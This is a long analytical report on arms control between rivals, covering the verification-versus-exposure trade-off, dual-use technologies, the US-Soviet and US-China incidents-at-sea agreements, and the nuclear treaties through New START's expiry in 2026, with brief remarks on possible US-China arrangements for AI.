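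A warning that an AI system has escaped its developers' control helps both countries and gives neither much that it could use later. But shared methods for making models follow instructions reliably are worth more to whichever country can deploy more models.

States may also negotiate to gain an advantage over a rival. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage as the purposes of arms talks, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued several of them at once in its 1972 treaty on missile defences. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that each side wants the shared benefits of a deal but also the best terms for itself, and that there is little use in working out how to enforce a deal until both are open to one in principle.

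### The trade-off between checking and exposure

Fear that the other side will cheat in secret is the usual explanation for why arms agreements are rare even when rivals have agreed on terms. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) finds this explanation incomplete, because a state can prove it is keeping an agreement by letting in foreign inspectors. With enough access, the inspectors would catch any cheating at once, and neither side would have to trust the other. The remaining question is why states refuse inspectors.

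Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals fail to cooperate on some matters because inspections reveal more than whether a country is complying. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns things that would help in attacking it.

In their model, an inspecting state and an inspected state bargain repeatedly over disputed issues. In each round, the inspected state can secretly invest in arms, and if the investment succeeds, it can demand better terms from then on. The inspecting state may notice the investment in time and respond with a costly step such as sanctions, an arms build-up or an attack. Under an agreement, the inspected state doesn't arm and gets better terms in return.

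To last, an agreement must meet what they call the transparency requirement, which is that cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλP − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Investing in arms costs k (not Grieco's k) and succeeds in any one round with probability λ. P is how much better off the state would be armed than caught and punished, and δ is the weight it puts on the next round compared with this one. The left-hand side is what the state stands to lose. S is the surplus an agreement creates by saving both sides the cost of arming or fighting. The cheater loses S if the arming succeeds, which reveals the cheating, or if the other side detects the investment first, which happens with probability τ. The smallest τ that satisfies the inequality is the least checking the agreement needs.

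Security also sets an upper limit on inspection. The inspecting state must not learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the agreement. No terms can satisfy both states if the total value they have to share is less than what the inspecting state could get by exploiting its new knowledge plus what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. An agreement is possible only if the least checking needed is below the most that the inspected state can tolerate.

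An example with invented numbers shows how narrow the gap can be. Suppose the disputed issues are worth 1 in each round, or 20 in total with δ at 0.95. A conflict would be worth 11 to the inspecting state and 8 to the inspected one, and would destroy the remaining 1. Arming lowers the inspected state's payoff by 0.2 a round and succeeds 10 percent of the time. Success raises the value of a conflict to that state from 8 to 16. Spies and satellites alone would have a 20 percent chance of detecting cheating in each round. If inspections exposed nothing but cheating, the two sides would need a 54 percent chance of detection. In the table, inspections also shift some of the value of a conflict from the inspected state to the inspecting one.

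| Value shifted by each ten extra points of detection | Least checking needed | Most checking tolerable | Agreement possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.10 | 59% | 61% | Barely |
| 0.20 | 64% | 41% | No |

The maximum falls quickly as inspections expose more. The minimum also rises, because an inspecting state that has become stronger has less reason to offer good terms.

The least checking needed also depends on how fast a cheater can succeed. If arming worked 15 percent of the time instead of 10, and inspections exposed nothing, it would rise from 54 to 99 percent. Coe and Vaynman show that without exposure some level of checking is always enough, however tempting it is to cheat, but they assume that only modest arming is possible within one round. A sudden jump in AI capability could break that assumption.

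"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" tests the argument on three settings, which together account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries. In one of them, Iraq after 1991, the government had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to get Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid the weapons programs also guarded Saddam, so inspecting it would have revealed how to reach him. On captured tapes, Iraqi officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. The United States took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

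Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. They failed to limit armies and air forces. France insisted on inspections, and Britain refused them partly because its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level" and it didn't want France or anyone else to find out. A government might likewise refuse inspections of its AI laboratories to hide that they were poorly protected against theft or further behind than its rival believed.

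In most Cold War arms talks, the superpowers had to weigh inspection against secrecy, and they agreed to inspections only when they could design ones that protected other secrets.

The Iraqi tapes are particularly good evidence because they record private conversations, and a government planning to cheat would also complain about spying in public. The 40 percent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it measures how much these rivals spent on arms, not how many failed negotiations the trade-off explains, and because Coe and Vaynman chose the settings.

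They suggest three things that could ease the trade-off. Better sensors could let a state check without inspectors. A neutral third party could inspect and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it, though, and they might not, given that the inspection teams in Iraq were penetrated. Open societies are also easier to watch from outside. China can already learn a lot about American AI from published sources, so Washington would probably press for inspections and Beijing would resist, as Moscow did.

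### Technologies with both civilian and military uses

How much an inspection exposes depends on the technology. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares technologies on two features. *Distinguishability* is how easily military uses can be told from civilian ones, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors would see.

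They classified 24 weapons technologies since the sixteenth century, some of which changed category over time, which gives 29 episodes.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets from 1970, early satellites | Agreements with few obstacles |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, several with intrusive inspections |
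| Easy to tell apart, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses | 5 | Drones, cyber weapons, later satellites | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone". Satellites moved into it around 1970. Until then, the United States could tell Soviet scientific satellites from weapons, and the two countries banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 without inspections. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or to wreck it, and armed forces and businesses came to depend on satellites for many purposes. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration explained that Washington couldn't verify a ban without inspections, and that inspections would disclose too much.

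Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. A military model may look just like a commercial one unless inspectors examine its inner workings, and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. They recommend managing behaviour rather than capabilities, because a state can observe its rival's actions without inspecting its systems. But the state can then respond only after the harm is done.

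Vaynman and Volpe's evidence applies only indirectly to AI. Their dataset leaves out components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons, and most military AI probably belongs in one of those groups. They also already knew which negotiations had failed when they classified the technologies. The dead zone has only five episodes, and one of them concerns motor vehicles, which few governments have wanted to restrict.

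Rivals can also avoid having to tell military and civilian uses apart by restricting both. Coe and Vaynman remark that if the interwar powers had banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, nobody would have needed to distinguish a tractor factory from a tank factory. A cap on all very large AI training runs would work the same way. Inspectors could count chips and measure power use without asking what a model was for, but both countries would give up the commercial value of the models they didn't train.

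### Linkage

An agreement can pass all these tests and still end because of an unrelated dispute. Linkage means suspending cooperation on one matter to protest about another or gain leverage on it. After a clash over territory, a government wants to show anger without starting a war. Cancelling a meeting is visible, takes little effort and is easy to reverse. The government may even see this as the safest response, since the alternative could be sending ships.

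How long a channel lasts depends on how often crises occur and how likely each one is to cut it. For illustration, if a crisis occurs every four years on average and each has an 80 percent chance of cutting the channel, the channel lasts an average of 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 years. If the chance is 10 percent, it lasts an average of 40 years.

| Chance that a crisis cuts the channel | Average life | Chance of lasting 5 years | Chance of lasting 10 years |
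|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 years | 37% | 14% |
| 40% | 10 years | 61% | 37% |
| 10% | 40 years | 88% | 78% |

The calculation assumes that crises come at random and that each is equally likely to end the channel. Real crises cluster and vary in severity. More frequent crises shorten every channel's average life in proportion, so with a crisis every two years the averages fall to 2.5, 5 and 20 years.

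Governments also often reopen channels they have suspended. If they restored the weakest channel a year after each cut, it would be open about five years in every six. That might be tolerable for joint research, but a line meant to carry warnings during a crisis would be nearly useless, because governments would shut it in four crises out of five.

### Five questions to ask of each arrangement

The research suggests five questions to ask about any arrangement between rivals.

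1. **What does each side lose without cooperation?** In Coe and Vaynman's model this is the surplus, which pays for everything else. The answer has to cover both governments, because an arrangement that only one of them needs gives the other a lever.

2. **What must each side expose?** This includes weaknesses as well as secrets, and things that inspectors or visiting scientists would learn by accident.

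3. **Can each side check the other unaided?** If satellites, spies or published information are enough, neither government has to admit inspectors. Some arrangements hardly need checking at all. A false warning might confuse the other side for a while, but it wouldn't give the sender a new weapon.

4. **Is the arrangement a tempting thing to suspend in protest?** High-level meetings with photographers are tempting, and so is anything the other side values more. The importance of an arrangement can therefore work both ways. If both governments would suffer from losing it, they have reason to protect it, but if one would suffer much more, the other may cut it first.

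5. **Who runs it, and how often do they meet?** Officers or engineers who deal with each other every month attract less attention than ministers, so their leaders run less of the risk that Colaresi found. Frequent contact may also give both sides a stake in continuing. This question has the least statistical support of the five, and the historical cases have to carry most of the weight.

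## Rules for ships and aircraft: the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and its US-China counterpart

The American and Soviet navies kept the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement going through the worst years of the late Cold War, and their officers met regularly to discuss it. The agreement only set rules for how crews should behave when they met at sea, and it didn't limit weapons or provide for inspectors. The United States and China have a similar arrangement, which has proved much easier to interrupt.

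### From collisions to an agreement

After the Cuban missile crisis the Soviet Union built a navy that could operate far from home, and the Vietnam War brought the two fleets closer together. In the late 1960s, according to the Federation of American Scientists, aircraft flew close to one another, ships bumped, and both sides made threatening moves. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships on successive days in the Sea of Japan. Crews also rehearsed attacks on each other. A captain who sees a gun turning towards his ship can't tell a drill from an attack, and may have only seconds to decide whether to fire first.

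The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate the agreement. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to their keeping the discussion practical and away from political attention. The US Navy Secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972, during Nixon's summit with Brezhnev.

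The main dispute was whether to set a fixed minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft. The Soviets wanted one, while the US Navy wanted only general rules of conduct. A fixed minimum is easier to enforce, but it would have given each fleet a moving zone that the other had to stay out of. The historian Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, recounts that Moscow gave way in return for a promise that the two sides could revisit the issue. They never settled it, and in 2016 a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet was still complaining that the agreement set no minimum distances.

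### What the agreement requires

Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid collisions, keep out of the other side's formations, and avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic. They may still watch the other navy, but from a safe distance. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights onto their bridges. They must use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together, and warn other vessels when submarines are exercising nearby.

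Pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with great caution. They may not make mock attacks on either, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. Each government also gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

These rules require each side to reveal very little. They don't limit how many ships either side may have or where those ships may go. Inspectors aren't needed either, because a crew can see the violation when the other side points a missile launcher at it.

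### The yearly review

Complaints go through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Delegations led by admirals meet once a year to review the past year's encounters, and the two countries take turns hosting.

Vice Admiral Weinel, who led the American side at the first review in 1973, told his delegation not to posture and to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets." *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) describes how the Soviet delegation's luggage went missing on the way to Washington. When the Soviet admiral asked where it was, Weinel replied, for reasons he never understood, that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. The admiral ordered breakfast and spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty.

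The reviews changed how crews behaved. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting and it stopped. The Soviets had also complained about how American fighters closed in on their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures.

### Afghanistan, flight 007 and Major Nicholson

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and the agreement's next review was due in Moscow on 12 May 1980. That April the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times around the *Harlan County*, a US Navy ship sent to watch an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, and Pentagon officials had already thought of delaying it or moving it to Vienna. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*,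 credits a legal adviser with saving it. The adviser argued that a postponement would let Moscow claim that Washington had breached the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about the *Harlan County*.

The Americans went to Moscow on schedule but declined the lavish outings that usually came with the visit. The Soviet officers were offended and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Hospitality remained limited under President Reagan. The Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 it saw the Smithsonian museums and a hardware store in Virginia. Defense Secretary Weinberger barred the 1982 American delegation from overnight trips outside Moscow. Winkler still describes the talks from 1981 to 1983 as cordial.

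On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 and killed all 269 people aboard. Soviet ships then harassed American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. Washington protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped. At the 1984 review, one American admiral found the Soviet delegation eager to repair the damage. Another American delegate thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement partly for the prestige of having its own dealings with the US Navy.

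In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer on an authorised observation mission. The shooting seems to have disrupted the review timetable more than either earlier crisis. Washington again cut back the hospitality, and the Soviet side appears to have postponed its visit in response, but the reviews continued. According to Winkler's doctoral dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, the agreement became the only direct contact between the two militaries as relations worsened, and officers used the meetings to raise other concerns.

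Cutting the dinners let Washington show its anger without giving up a forum it needed. Cancelling the review would have breached the agreement. But if hurt pride did delay the 1985 meeting, cutting the dinners still did some harm.

### How much credit the agreement deserves

Descriptions of the fall in incidents are better than the counts. Winkler says the number "dropped off substantially" in the agreement's first decade, and Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a later book by Winkler, mentions more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972. That is roughly seven a year up to 2016, but the total combines Soviet, Russian and Chinese encounters and leaves out the years before the agreement, so it can't be used to measure a fall from them.

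Even good incident counts would be hard to interpret. Officers who expect to present cases at a yearly review have more reason to report minor ones, so recorded incidents could rise even if behaviour improved.

Relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving in the early 1970s, and American forces were leaving Vietnam. Both changes would have reduced dangerous encounters without any agreement, so their decline in the agreement's first few years is weak evidence that it worked.

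The 1980s are a better test of whether good relations alone had reduced the old harassment, because relations worsened while a more assertive American naval strategy brought the fleets into closer contact. *Cold War at sea* finds that behaviour stayed correct with small exceptions, and that talks between the navies changed conduct more than ordinary diplomacy did. The exceptions include the *Harlan County* case and an incident in February 1988, when Soviet warships rammed two American ships asserting a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The 1972 rules were written for the high seas, and the two governments settled that dispute with a separate statement on the law of passage.

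The agreement probably accounts for much of the restraint of the 1980s and less of the earlier fall in incidents. It succeeded most clearly in getting each navy to drop particular habits after the other complained.

The 1972 agreement also outlasted the Soviet Union. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed agreements of this kind with Moscow. The reviews with Russia lapsed for several years at a time, but the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records one held seven years after Russia seized Crimea.

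### The US-China agreement of 1998 and the 2001 collision

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It set up regular meetings about safety at sea but, unlike the 1972 agreement, contained no rules for crews.

The two governments disagree about what foreign militaries may do between the edge of a country's territorial sea and 200 nautical miles from its coast. Washington holds that they may sail, fly and gather intelligence there as on the high seas, while Beijing holds that the coastal state may object to surveillance. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* presents the 1998 agreement as one American response to this disagreement, alongside diplomatic protests and continued operations in the disputed zone.

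On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3, an aircraft that collects electronic signals, about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for eleven days, until the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the death and for the landing without clearance. Chinese specialists examined the aircraft, and the United States got it back in pieces in July.

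The 1998 agreement was of little use in those eleven days because it provided no emergency line and no rule that either side could accuse the other of breaking. A rule like the one for pilots in the 1972 agreement would have helped Washington argue that the fighter had come too close, but China mainly objected to the EP-3 being there at all.

The two militaries discussed the collision under the agreement that September in Guam. The US State Department's Office of International Information Programs (2002) described the April 2002 session as the third annual meeting. It took place more than four years after the signing, so the meetings had fallen behind schedule.

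### The 2014 rules and what each side wants

The US and Chinese defence ministries finally adopted rules in November 2014, in a memorandum on safe behaviour in air and maritime encounters. It draws on international collision law and on a non-binding code for unplanned encounters that Pacific navies had adopted that year. In 2015 the ministries added an annex on encounters between aircraft. Their yearly meetings now had rules to review, as the US-Soviet meetings always had.

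| | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | In the 1972 agreement from the start | None in 1998; a memorandum in 2014 |
| Who attends | Delegations from the two navies, led by admirals | Officers of the US Pacific command, its fleet and air forces, with the Chinese navy and air force |
| Where the ships meet | Oceans worldwide | Mostly near China |
| What each side wants | Both want to operate freely without a collision | Washington wants safer interceptions; Beijing wants less surveillance |
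| Effect of political crises | Less ceremony, occasional delay | No meetings from December 2021 to April 2024 |

Attendance and rules probably matter less than what the two sides want. The Soviet navy also sailed far from home and watched foreign fleets, so rules protecting surveillance ships also protected its own. Most encounters between American and Chinese forces happen near China, where the Americans are doing the watching.

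The difference was clear when the two sides met in Shanghai in April 2025. The Americans said the purpose was to reduce "unsafe and unprofessional" Chinese actions, Ali and Stewart reported for Reuters. The Chinese navy blamed extensive American reconnaissance around China for the risk of miscalculation, according to Gulf Times (2025). An interception that frightens a surveillance crew may be useful to Beijing because it discourages further surveillance.

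China can use the meetings as leverage because Washington wants them more. In August 2022, in a dispute over Taiwan, Beijing called off several military exchanges, including these talks. The 2014 rules were already in force but did not prevent the cancellation.

The rules didn't prevent risky behaviour either. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The increase began before the meetings stopped, so their suspension can't be the whole cause. American officials reported a decline after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023, months before the talks resumed. Orders from China's leaders seem to affect its pilots more than what officers agree in their meetings.

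Some American critics oppose a US-China version of the Soviet agreement. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that such an agreement would cast the relationship as a new Cold War, that China's record of broken promises in the South China Sea makes it a poor partner, and that existing collision rules are enough. But those rules don't give the two navies a yearly meeting where they can raise complaints, and much of the Soviet agreement's benefit came from that meeting. The critics are right, though, that the American and Soviet navies had more in common than the American and Chinese navies do.

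That may be changing as China's navy grows and operates farther from home. The more often Chinese ships work near Guam, Alaska or Australia, the more Beijing will want protection for ships that watch foreign coasts.

### The talks in 2026

The two militaries have held the talks twice a year since resuming them in April 2024. The Shanghai session of April 2025 went ahead in the same week as large Chinese military exercises around Taiwan. In 2026 they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. According to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), they reviewed how both sides had applied the 2014 rules over the year and exchanged ideas for the 2027 meeting.

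A separate working group deals with quick communication in a crisis, which the 1998 agreement did not provide in 2001. The group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. A civilian Pentagon official led the American side and a senior colonel led the Chinese side, and they discussed adding channels and using them faster, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

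After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, both governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communications and agreed on a channel for AI incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the militaries would sign a memorandum "as soon as possible".

By mid-November the two governments had not signed the memorandum. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine Profile, cites a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the talks, while negotiators tried to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. This is a second-hand account from unnamed sources, but Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026),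 published the day after the Shenzhen meeting, mentions no signature. It quotes a Chinese military analyst on the value of "establishing and improving" hotlines between the two militaries.

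## Limits on weapons with and without inspection: the nuclear treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Incidents at Sea Agreement did not limit how many ships either navy could build. A day later, at the same Moscow summit in May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements that did limit weapons, and later leaders signed several more. The two governments had also just signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned biological weapons outright and provided for no inspections.

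| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Launchers for long-range missiles | Its own satellites and radars | 1972–1977 | Ran out; both sides kept to it informally |
| ABM Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | Its own satellites and radars | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, all banned | Satellites, data exchange, and inspectors until 2001 | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
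| START | Long-range launchers and their warheads | Satellites, data exchange, inspectors | 1994–2009 | Ran out; New START followed 14 months later |
| New START | Long-range launchers and their warheads | Satellites, data exchange, inspectors | 2011–2026 | Ran out with no successor |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons, all banned | No agreed means | Since 1975 | Still in force |

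### Counting silos from space

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of silos and submarine tubes that fire long-range missiles, known as launchers. The United States had 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Each side could add submarine tubes up to a ceiling if it scrapped older missiles.

The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see them. A silo is a concrete shaft that takes a year or more to build and can't be moved. Missile submarines come out of a few known shipyards, and anyone with a good photograph can count their hatches. Spare missiles and warheads are easier to hide, since a missile can sit in a shed and a warhead fits in a lorry. Large data centres are visible in some of the same ways as silos.

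Diplomats use the term *national technical means* for a country's own satellites, radars and listening posts when it uses them to check another country's compliance. The 1972 agreements barred both sides from interfering with the other's equipment or deliberately hiding weapons from it. Accepting these checks exposed little more to the other side, because the satellites would have taken the same pictures without an agreement.

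The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, and after 1974 only one, with at most 100 interceptors at each. Neither side could protect its whole territory from retaliation, so neither could hope to gain by striking first. Nationwide defences also need very large radars, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edges of each country, facing outwards.

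In 1983 American satellites found such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Moscow insisted that it was for tracking spacecraft. Washington complained for six years, until the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to demolish the radar. The treaty survived this serious breach and ended in 2002, after President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice. He wanted defences against missiles from countries such as Iran and North Korea, and Washington wasn't accusing Russia of cheating at the time.

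Counting launchers had a large flaw, because a satellite can't see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. From 1970 the United States replaced single-warhead missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three. The 550 silos that eventually held the new missiles still counted as 550 launchers, but they contained 1,650 warheads. The strategist Thomas Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" for this sort of reason (Cameron 2020, *What History Can Teach*). Negotiators argued over numbers of weapons rather than their accuracy, speed and warheads per target, which did more to make a first strike thinkable.

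The Interim Agreement ran out in October 1977. Both governments said they would respect it while they negotiated a successor, SALT II, which they signed in 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to put off ratifying SALT II. Both sides broadly kept to the treaty anyway until November 1986, when the Reagan administration, which accused Moscow of several violations, deliberately went over one of its limits.

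No treaty in force limited long-range offensive nuclear weapons between October 1977 and December 1994. For the first nine of those years, the United States and the Soviet Union still stayed close to the agreed numbers, without inspectors. *The Aftermath*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), is therefore not quite right that February 2026 was the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons.

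### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missile. A ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because finding one banned missile proves a violation and inspectors don't need to know the total. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles while the other side's inspectors watched.

American inspectors also spent 13 years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one. The Americans could measure what came out of the gate, and scan it if it was large enough to hold the banned missile, but they couldn't inspect the inside of the factory. They therefore learned very little beyond whether the factory was still making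 the banned missile.

These inspection rights ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and American intelligence later said Russia had begun developing it in the 2000s. Russia denied the accusation and made its own against the United States. The Trump administration withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

Inspectors at the Votkinsk gate would not have seen the cruise missile, because a different company developed it in a different city. Their departure therefore does little to explain why Russia cheated. American intelligence discovered the missile without the inspectors' help.

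The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, was the first to limit long-range warheads as well as launchers. It capped each side at 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. To avoid looking inside every missile, the negotiators assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors made spot checks that no missile carried more.

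The Soviet Union had also put long-range missiles on trucks and trains, which are hard to track by satellite. START therefore confined the trucks to small declared areas. Several times a year, either side could ask the other to open the garage roofs at a base and park the launchers outside to be counted by satellite. Five months after the signing, the Soviet Union broke up, and Russia took over its obligations.

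A second START treaty would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it never took effect. Russia declared that it was no longer bound by the treaty in June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

### What an inspector could find under New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including those not in use. The treaty counted unused launchers to stop either country from expanding its deployed forces quickly.

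Each side gave the other detailed data twice a year, told it when weapons moved, and accepted up to 18 inspections a year. Ten of these could be at bases with deployed weapons. The hosts said how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. Technicians took off its nose cone and covered the warheads, so the inspectors could count them but learned nothing about their design.

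Inspectors check one missile per visit, but their chance of catching a violation grows with each visit. If a share f of a country's missiles secretly carry an extra warhead, the chance that at least one of n random checks finds such a missile is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Missiles with an undeclared warhead | Chance of discovery in a year (10 checks) | Chance of discovery in three years (30 checks) |
|---|---|---|
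| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |

This assumes that all ten inspections go to missile bases and that crews can't remove warheads once they know inspectors are coming. Russia had about 500 deployed missiles, so cheating on a tenth of them would have added about 50 warheads, or 3 percent of the limit. Cheating on a scale small enough to escape notice would hardly have been worth doing, since both countries could already destroy each other many times over.

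The treaty was looser about bombers, counting each one as a single warhead, whatever it could carry, because its weapons were normally in storage. FAS estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers and could load hundreds of them within days or weeks. The negotiators accepted a large undercount to get a rule that was easy to check.

### Russia's suspension in 2023

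Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after 328 visits. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, saying that sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. Inspections took place in only the first nine of the treaty's fifteen years in force.

On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Russia would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms talks. Russia stopped exchanging data but said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers.

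Isachenkov (2023), in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, reported that a senior Russian diplomat said Russia had also stopped giving notice of its missile tests. The next day Moscow clarified that it would still announce launches of long-range missiles under a separate 1988 agreement. Russia thus cut off inspectors and data but kept a simple warning meant to prevent a test from looking like an attack.

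The United States stopped sending its own data in response. In June 2023 it offered talks on a new arms control framework without preconditions (Madhani, 2023, *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*), but Russia would not discuss it separately from the war in Ukraine.

Without inspectors, the United States again relied on satellites and other intelligence. The State Department judged that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, though it was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over it at times. FAS notes that the judgement rested on these national technical means. Satellites in the 1970s could not have supported such a precise judgement, but analysts in 2024 also had a decade of inspections and declarations to build on. Russia's last public declaration, from September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one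 below the limit.

### After the treaty expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year, without inspections, if the United States did the same. President Trump called it a good idea but never formally replied. In an interview published in January 2026 and quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), he said of the treaty, "if it expires, it expires."

New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding, which the Kremlin confirmed but American officials did not. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The nuclear specialists Lewis and Stein (2026),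 in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described the reported understanding as a handshake deal and saw little agreement on what should follow it.

Half a year after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had declined to discuss extending the limits. In September the Kremlin complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). According to Kommersant, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that there were no grounds to expect formal talks with Washington, with or without China.

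The United States and Russia may still be within the old limits, and neither has announced that it will exceed them. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva said the Americans were not yet talking about adding warheads, though they had confirmed that they were ready to, according to the Russian state news site Vesti. His statement is more credible because he was blaming Washington for the treaty's end.

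Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *World nuclear forces* that the end of New START removed the official figures on deployed weapons from public debate, which makes US and Russian deployments harder to track. SIPRI, which published the chapter, expects deployments to rise on both sides. FAS estimates that the two arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded every missile and bomber to its maximum. That would take years for some weapons, however, and would limit what commanders could do with the rest.

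American policy is mixed. A law of July 2025 provided $62 million towards reopening four sealed launch tubes on each American missile submarine. But in August 2026 the Pentagon was preparing nuclear guidance that would put less weight on destroying enemy missiles before launch, an aim that has driven much of the demand for more warheads. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) suggests that this could help avoid a race in long-range weapons, but with greater reliance on smaller ones.

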